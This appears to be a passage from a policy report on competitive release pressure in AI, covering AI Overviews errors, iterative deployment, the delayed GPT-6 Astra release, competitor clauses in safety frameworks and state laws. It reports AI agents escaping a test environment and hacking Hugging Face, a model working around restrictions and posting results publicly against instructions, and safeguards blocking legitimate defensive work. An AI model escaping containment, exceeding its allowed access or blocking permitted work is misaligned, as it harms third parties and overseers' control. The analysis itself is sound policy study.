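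A larger study avoided that problem by using searches that were trending at the time. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected Overviews from 55,393 searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The pages Google cited contradicted 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%. An unsupported claim can still be true, so these percentages don't show how many claims were false. More credible sources would not necessarily help, because the study found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether the Overview represented it accurately.

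New kinds of error also kept appearing. Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, recounted that words such as "ignore" and "remember" confused the system in May 2026, and that in June a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" felt the Overview was flirting.

### Curing a fault and containing it

A developer can cure a fault, which means making the failure rarer or impossible. It can also contain the fault, by limiting how many people encounter it, on which subjects, and how much they rely on the result. Developers had several ways to contain false answers in 2023 and 2024, when they had no cure:

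- They could restrict access, as Google did at first with Bard's waiting list and with the opt-in trial of Overviews.
- They could shorten conversations, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat.
- They could warn users, as Google did by calling Bard an experiment.
- They could withhold a feature where mistakes would be most dangerous.

Withholding a feature only where it does the most harm can prevent much of the harm and keep most of the feature. Suppose, for illustration, that health questions account for a tenth of Overviews but half of the harm they do. If Google stopped showing Overviews for health questions, it would halve the harm and keep nine tenths of the feature without improving the model.

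Google already used this method for some subjects. It said in 2024 that it aimed not to show Overviews for hard news, and Xu and colleagues found that they appeared much less often for politically sensitive searches. Google was less strict about health. In January 2026, the Guardian found Overviews that wrongly told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods and gave misleading information about liver tests. Google then removed Overviews for two searches about normal liver test ranges, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*. But according to KFF's *Google’s AI Overviews in Search Results May Give Harmful Health Information*, similar searches could still produce harmful summaries. Blocking individual searches works poorly because people can ask the same question in many ways.

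Warnings are weaker still, because they work only if users notice them and can check the answer. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, accused Google of making its warnings on medical answers too inconspicuous. Checking can also be difficult. In Oumi's February test, the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers, up from 37% in October. A user who followed the links would often have been unable to tell whether an answer was right.

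Containment has drawbacks. A chatbot that refuses medical questions doesn't help someone who can't afford a doctor, and a waiting list denies people a product they may want. But a company has to weigh these drawbacks when it chooses a form of release, whether or not a cure exists. The lack of a cure explains why Overviews made mistakes in May 2024, but not why Google put them at the top of everyone's search results instead of keeping them optional, or why it did not exclude health questions.

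### The case for learning from real users

The main argument for iterative deployment is that testers cannot find everything, as Microsoft's Kevin Scott said about Bing Chat and Google said about Overviews.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the fullest case for early release. OpenAI expects AI to improve gradually, one system at a time. If so, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one, while mistakes still do relatively little harm. Early release also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner. On this view, a developer that kept its systems private until they were nearly perfect would be releasing a powerful product with no experience of how people use it.

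There is good evidence for the claim about testing. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods, and monitored its behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model did things the company's existing tests had missed, such as working around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added monitoring that assesses a whole series of actions rather than each one separately, before restoring limited access.

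But OpenAI learned this without releasing the model to the public. A developer can start with a few thousand users, which is enough to find most faults. Even the 300,000 conversations needed to catch a 1-in-100,000 failure could come from 30,000 people having ten each. So the need to learn from use is a good reason for a limited release, but a much weaker one for giving the product to everyone at once.

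### Replies to that case

Early release makes later products safer only if the developer applies the lesson before the next release. Developers often acted quickly on failures in a new product. Within weeks of ChatGPT's debut, for example, OpenAI used feedback to revise its instructions to the people who rate the model's answers, according to *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023). Developers were worse at applying such lessons to the next product. Microsoft opened its Bing preview despite the complaints from India, and OpenAI allegedly tested GPT-4o for self-harm with single prompts despite Bing Chat's trouble in long conversations. This reply has the most support from the cases here. Release pressure also makes the problem worse, because a developer that hurries its next launch has less time to use what it learned from the last one.

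Developers never hear about some failures. People post screenshots of advice to eat glue because it is funny, but a cancer patient who follows bad dietary advice during treatment may never find out that it was bad. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when such advice causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. The Guardian published its findings about 20 months after Overviews launched, and Google removed the liver-test summaries only then, so learning from users had apparently not been enough.

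Another objection is that the people harmed did not agree to be testers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He overstated the contrast with other industries, since software companies have long sold products with known bugs. The objection is also fairly weak for ChatGPT and Bard, whose users chose to try a chatbot and saw a warning that it made mistakes.

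The case is much stronger for Google's AI Overviews. More than 2 billion people see them, and many may not realize that a machine wrote the answer. The harm can also fall on people who never made the search. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) covers a ruling from June 2026. By October, two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026), which also describes how a system can combine true facts about different people or companies into a false statement about one of them. The subject of such a statement had no chance to read or accept a disclaimer. If other courts follow, Google will bear more of the cost of these errors and have more reason to limit them.

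The case for early release also weakens as systems become more dangerous. Releasing a flawed system is worthwhile if it does less harm than developers later prevent by learning from it, which is most plausible when the system is weak. The lessons must also apply to the next system. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and changes are small, and he doubted that the changes between OpenAI's models would always be that small.

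Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worried that OpenAI was coming to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back. As a counterexample, he cited GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. OpenAI now attributes that caution to its old belief that AI would advance in a sudden leap. Brundage, who worked on the release, said that it was iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each stage. If he is right, iterative deployment never required developers to release quickly or to everyone.

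The cases here support this last objection less directly, because most of the failures were embarrassing rather than catastrophic, and the companies could change the product within days. But OpenAI accepts the principle. It expects that some future models may be too risky for general release, and says it might restrict them to trusted users or release only the tools they produce. A harmless incident with its long-running model shows why. The model was told to share some results only inside the company, but it also posted them publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other researchers had already seen the method and later used it in their own work.

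## Releases held back despite rivals, and safety policies that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic held models back several times in 2025 and 2026 while a rival was close, which would rarely happen if competition compelled developers to release. In most of these cases the company feared that people would use the model to cause serious harm, and the delays lasted weeks or months.

### The open-weight model and Claude Mythos

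In March 2025 OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Altman postponed the release twice. In June he gave a product-related reason, saying his researchers had done something unexpected that needed more time. On 11 July he said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests. Unlike a faulty chatbot, which a company can withdraw within days, an open-weight model can't be recalled once people have copied it. OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August.

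Chinese companies already offered good open-weight models when Altman postponed the release a second time, and Moonshot AI released another, Kimi K2, that same day. The delay may have been a cautious choice that put the company at a disadvantage, or the company may not have wanted to release a model that would compare badly with its rivals' models. The timing alone doesn't show which.

Anthropic's case is clearer. In April 2026 it withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because people might exploit its abilities, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026). OpenAI announced a model for cybersecurity professionals the same month. In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, called that release "deliberately more conservative",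 as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

### How OpenAI delayed Astra

The best-documented delay is that of Astra, which OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra:

- **July 2026.** During a test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. OpenAI had turned off its usual product safeguards for the test, and it learned of the attack about a week later. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused some training of its newest models for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring.
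- **7 August.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.
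- **18 August.** OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold.
- **28 August.** OpenAI restarted that run.
- **1 September.** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.
- **3 September.** OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised access for paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

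OpenAI gave Astra a limited release 27 days after its first warning about the model. A spokesperson said the release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by whatever it monitored. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts told Fortune the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI has not said how much revenue it lost by launching later, which is the most important cost for release pressure.

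OpenAI warned that its safeguards would also sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Hugging Face had already had this problem when it tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the work, so Hugging Face turned to an open-weight Chinese model.

Most of this comes from OpenAI's own announcements, but it has some outside support. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration of its plans to delay the release. In the week of the first announcement about Astra, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Staff have little to gain from admitting at such a conference that their security needed work.

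### How much restraint the Astra delay required

OpenAI slowed down when its main rival, Anthropic, said that no pause on Anthropic's own most capable models would be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Anthropic said this on 14 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative, which suggests that it was behind. If so, its slowdown doesn't fit the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which the firm that is behind always races.

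However, OpenAI had several reasons to pause that had little to do with the public's safety. Its agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. A company would want to fix insecure systems even if it cared only about itself. Several senior safety staff had also already left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but that more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

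Limiting Astra's hacking abilities to selected customers also cost OpenAI less than it might seem. According to Forlini, the company saw sales of AI for cyberdefense as a critical source of revenue. Governments and operators of important infrastructure are among the most valuable customers for such a product, and they got access first.

The delay of a few weeks in the Astra case shows that competition does not always force an immediate release, but strong release pressure may still have shortened the delay. Without a rival, OpenAI might have spent three months on the same safeguards. Freedman thought that how long and thorough such efforts were would depend partly on market pressure.

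### What the delayed releases have in common

In all these cases the feared harm was severe or hard to reverse, whereas the makers of Bard and Bing Chat expected to fix most failures after launch. Other features that might explain the delays are less consistent across the cases.

A written threshold mattered for Astra. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, before any release, and OpenAI acted within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical. But the rules were incomplete. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update them before any model reached that level, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting them on 18 August.

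Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without such a threshold. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's safety policy had never listed cyberattacks as a formal category of risk, and that a rewrite two months earlier had removed its existing references to them. A written threshold can help stop a release, but a company may hold a model back without one.

Public scrutiny was intense in August 2026. The Hugging Face attack was recent, the administration was designing a voluntary process for reviewing models before release, and members of Congress were promoting an AI Kill Switch Act, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The open-weight model had faced much less political attention a year earlier. The role of legal liability in the delay is harder to judge. California didn't sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack until November, so the lawsuit can't have caused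 the delay, but the company's lawyers may well have expected to be sued.

The April decision may have been easier because OpenAI and Anthropic were both restricting access to their models' hacking abilities, so neither had to fear that the other would immediately sell the same thing to everyone. Restraint by rivals poorly explains OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training in August, because Anthropic did not do the same.

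### Embarrassing faults and catastrophic faults

Many of these cases fit the hypothesis that developers give in to competitive pressure when a model's fault is merely embarrassing, but hold the model back when the fault could be catastrophic. Google released Bard, which gave false answers, and OpenAI released an update that flattered users. But OpenAI and Anthropic held back models that could help hackers.

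The decision rule predicts this pattern. In the earlier invented example, an eight-week delay costs $160 million. If a failure would cost the company $400 million, waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of failure by more than 40 percentage points. If a failure would cost $20 billion, a cut of more than 0.8 points is enough, so a company doesn't need to be unusually responsible to wait.

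But the rule counts only the company's own losses, which can't exceed what the company is worth. If a firm worth $1 trillion acted only in its owners' interest, it would try no harder to prevent a disaster that did $10 trillion of damage than one that did $1 trillion. Its incentive to wait therefore stops growing once the potential damage exceeds the firm's value.

The evidence against the hypothesis is fairly strong. Some of the supposedly embarrassing faults were linked to deaths. Georgetown Law describes ChatGPT telling a user that he could jump off a 19-story building and fly if he believed hard enough, and a man with serious mental illness who died after becoming romantically attached to the chatbot. Harms like these fell outside OpenAI's framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published ten days before the sycophantic update, limited the framework to risks that were,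 among other things, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and moved persuasion out of it. A harm that builds up over months of conversation with one user is unlikely to meet those criteria, even if many users suffer it.

Companies have also held back releases for fear of embarrassment. Before ChatGPT, this fear helped keep Google's LaMDA private for more than a year, although nobody thought LaMDA could cause a catastrophe. Whether a company releases an embarrassing product seems to depend heavily on how much harm it expects from the embarrassment.

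Developers have not always resisted competitive pressure, even when the risk was catastrophic. OpenAI squeezed its tests for such risks into a week before it launched GPT-4o. It also relied on monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning as a safeguard, although that reasoning had become harder to monitor (Patience, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*).

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack, yet it was still OpenAI's leading product on 1 September. In a later simulation of the test that had led to the attack, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI reasonably argued that these runs had no product safeguards and that those safeguards would have prevented the original incident. But that means it kept selling a model with a known and serious fault because it thought it could contain the fault, much as Microsoft and Google did with less dangerous faults.

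In these cases, developers seem to wait when they expect a failure to be sudden, easy to trace to them and very damaging to the company. Catastrophic faults usually fit this description, as did bad headlines for Google in 2022, but slow harm to individual users often doesn't. This conclusion is tentative because the recent delays involve only two companies, and both chose which delays to announce.

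### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI said in April 2025 that it may lower its safeguards in response to a competitor: if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism.

The full policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, attaches conditions that make the clause narrower than that sentence suggests. OpenAI must:

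- rigorously confirm that the rival has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards;
- judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the change;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The clause is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a world that already contains other models. If criminals can get everything they want from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model inconvenience honest users and stop almost no crime.

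Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a rival's equally capable model blocks 50%. Attackers try OpenAI's model first and then the rival's, and the two sets of safeguards fail independently. An attacker then gets help in 52.5% of cases (5% from OpenAI, plus half of the remaining 95%). If OpenAI lowers its blocking rate to just above 50%, attackers get help in nearly 75% of cases. OpenAI would meet the last condition, because its safeguards would still be better than the rival's, but it would clearly fail the one about overall risk. In this example, lowering safeguards would be harmless only if the rival blocked almost nothing.

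So the clause would rarely permit much if OpenAI applied it strictly, but OpenAI decides how strictly to apply it. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from an AI governance research institute, argues that companies find it very hard to measure a competitor's capabilities and safeguards, and may wrongly conclude that they can relax their own safeguards without adding risk. It also points out that accidents, such as bad health advice, probably increase with the number of users. Dangerous advice from one chatbot is just as dangerous to the user who gets it if a rival's chatbot is worse.

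GovAI notes that other industries, including nuclear energy and transport, also use marginal risk, but that measuring it against competitors is unusual. An airline would not normally defend a maintenance failure by showing that a rival's planes were in worse condition.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. The policy doesn't require a public announcement when this consideration influences an ordinary release, so outsiders wouldn't know if the group became more tolerant of risk because a competitor had launched a model. They would know if OpenAI formally invoked the clause, provided it followed its own rules.

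The group's recommendations then go to OpenAI's leaders, who make the final decision. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, conclude from the policy's wording that it leaves the company free to choose. OpenAI did more for Astra than the policy requires on this reading, since it strengthened its safeguards and did not cite a rival as a reason to relax them.

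### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, dropped a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. That promise had implied a pause if the measures weren't ready.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

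Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It had found that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so a company that paused would have a weak case for asking others to pause. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that some of the strictest measures might be impossible for one company alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that found that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers was "currently not possible". These reasons would apply to some extent even if Anthropic had no close competitor, so rivalry explains only part of the change.

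The old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at GovAI, trace an escape clause through the earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent measures. Under the old policy Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Now it starts with looser ones and promises to tighten them in certain situations:

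| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
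| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could replace or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI.

The table includes no commitment for when release pressure is greatest, which is when a competitor is close and has weak safeguards. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its commitments don't cover, but this leaves the decision to managers who would be under pressure from the same competitor.

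Williams and Freund mainly object that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have attracted attention and shown governments that the danger was serious, whereas a report in which the company admits high risk while defending a release will get a much milder reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. And if collective action is really the problem, they say, Anthropic should do more to promote regulation.

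They still came to prefer the new policy overall. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old rules gave it a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have been so expensive. The new policy kept existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk. Their argument is persuasive as a defense of honesty, but in making it they also concede that competition had already made the promise hard to believe.

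Anthropic admitted in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Six months later, Astra was a partial test. OpenAI alone paused some training, and when it released the model, it claimed to have overtaken Anthropic's best. Evidently, one company could pause briefly and still compete. Anthropic's argument is stronger for a pause of a year or more, which no leading developer has tried.

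### Google DeepMind, Meta and the wider industry

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a similar provision. When Google decides whether a model that criminals could misuse is safe enough to release, it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. Google reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this provision does not require the company to announce the adjustment or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

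Google does not list rivals' models among the factors it uses to judge whether a model might cause harm through its own misaligned behavior. This distinction is sensible because a criminal can switch from one model to another, while a second model that acts against its instructions adds to the danger from the first. If each of two models had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 2%. For security against theft, however, Google may accept the level of protection that others apply to similar models.

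The framework also says some safeguards will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It is unclear who at Google could refuse to release a model on these grounds. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when its teams disagree.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its thresholds on how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic plan. Rivals' models could affect that judgment indirectly, since a model adds less help if people can already get the same help elsewhere, but Meta's wording is much vaguer on this point than OpenAI's or Google's.

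According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer that measures risk against a fixed standard has a clear and consistent benchmark but may fall behind others with looser safeguards. Measuring only the risk it adds lets a developer keep up, but its standard will then drift as the market changes. If every company took that approach, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them.

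These policies are useful evidence of release pressure because the companies published them before the launches they might apply to. They show that several developers consider it legitimate to take less care because of a rival, but not that any particular launch went ahead for that reason.

Developers also benefit from attributing their decisions to competition. A company that says its competitors left it no choice appears less responsible for its decision, keeps the loyalty of staff who wanted more caution, and strengthens its case for rules that would bind those competitors too. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed its change of policy on both "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

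Companies cite rivals when they defend a general policy, but they tend to deny that a rival influenced a specific launch, as Google's Elizabeth Reid did about Bard and OpenAI's Fidji Simo did about GPT-5.2. Citing competition in general attracts sympathy, whereas admitting that a launch date moved because of a rival's announcement could hurt the company in court. Both kinds of statement therefore deserve less weight than internal documents about a particular release.

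### Proposals to slow every developer at once

If each company rushes because the others do, a rule that slows all of them should put each one at much less of a disadvantage than slowing alone would. On 28 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced his company's pause, he similarly said that laboratories and countries needed ways to coordinate.

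Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or obligation, with no fixed delay. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, was among those who thought voluntary pauses were far too weak. He said it would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" for humans to stay in charge, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

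In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

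In the decision rule, a compulsory wait would make delay less damaging to a company, because the company would no longer lose ground to a rival that skipped the wait. But Amodei's version would apply to the use of new models in research, so a company could still rush a chatbot to market with a known fault. Outside testing would affect product launches more directly, especially if the testers could stop a release. It would also work only on companies the law can reach, which would exclude Chinese developers.

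David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is plausible because a rich company can afford testing and evaluators more easily than a new competitor, and a company near the front gains if everyone has to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, as one would expect if the leaders wanted to protect their position.

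The companies would also support regulation if they were caught in a real collective action problem and wanted a way out, so their support can't settle the matter. The details of a proposed law would be more informative. Rules that mainly restrict the largest training runs would fall hardest on the companies proposing them, while expensive paperwork required of every developer would support Sacks's view.

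### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. TensorFeed summarizes California's SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the New York and Illinois laws.

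| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits every year from 2028 |

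None of these duties sets a minimum testing time or requires a regulator's approval before a release. New York's law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. In the invented example, where a week's delay costs a company $20 million because of a rival, a nine-hour delay would cost more than that fine.

The laws are more likely to work by exposing what companies do. A developer that must report incidents and protect whistleblowers has more reason to expect that an ignored warning will become public. The Illinois audits could also reveal whether a company followed its own review process, which outsiders have had to work out from leaks. And if rivals can see one another's precautions, each has less reason to assume that the others are skipping them.

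Requiring companies to follow the frameworks they publish rewards them for promising little. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI says its document applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices beyond what the law requires. A company could therefore break a promise in its voluntary policy without breaking the law.

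These laws require frameworks for catastrophic risk, which would mostly not cover faults like Bard's false answers, Bing Chat's insults and ChatGPT's flattery. So the main legal pressure on developers to fix such faults before launch still comes from lawsuits by people who say the products harmed them.
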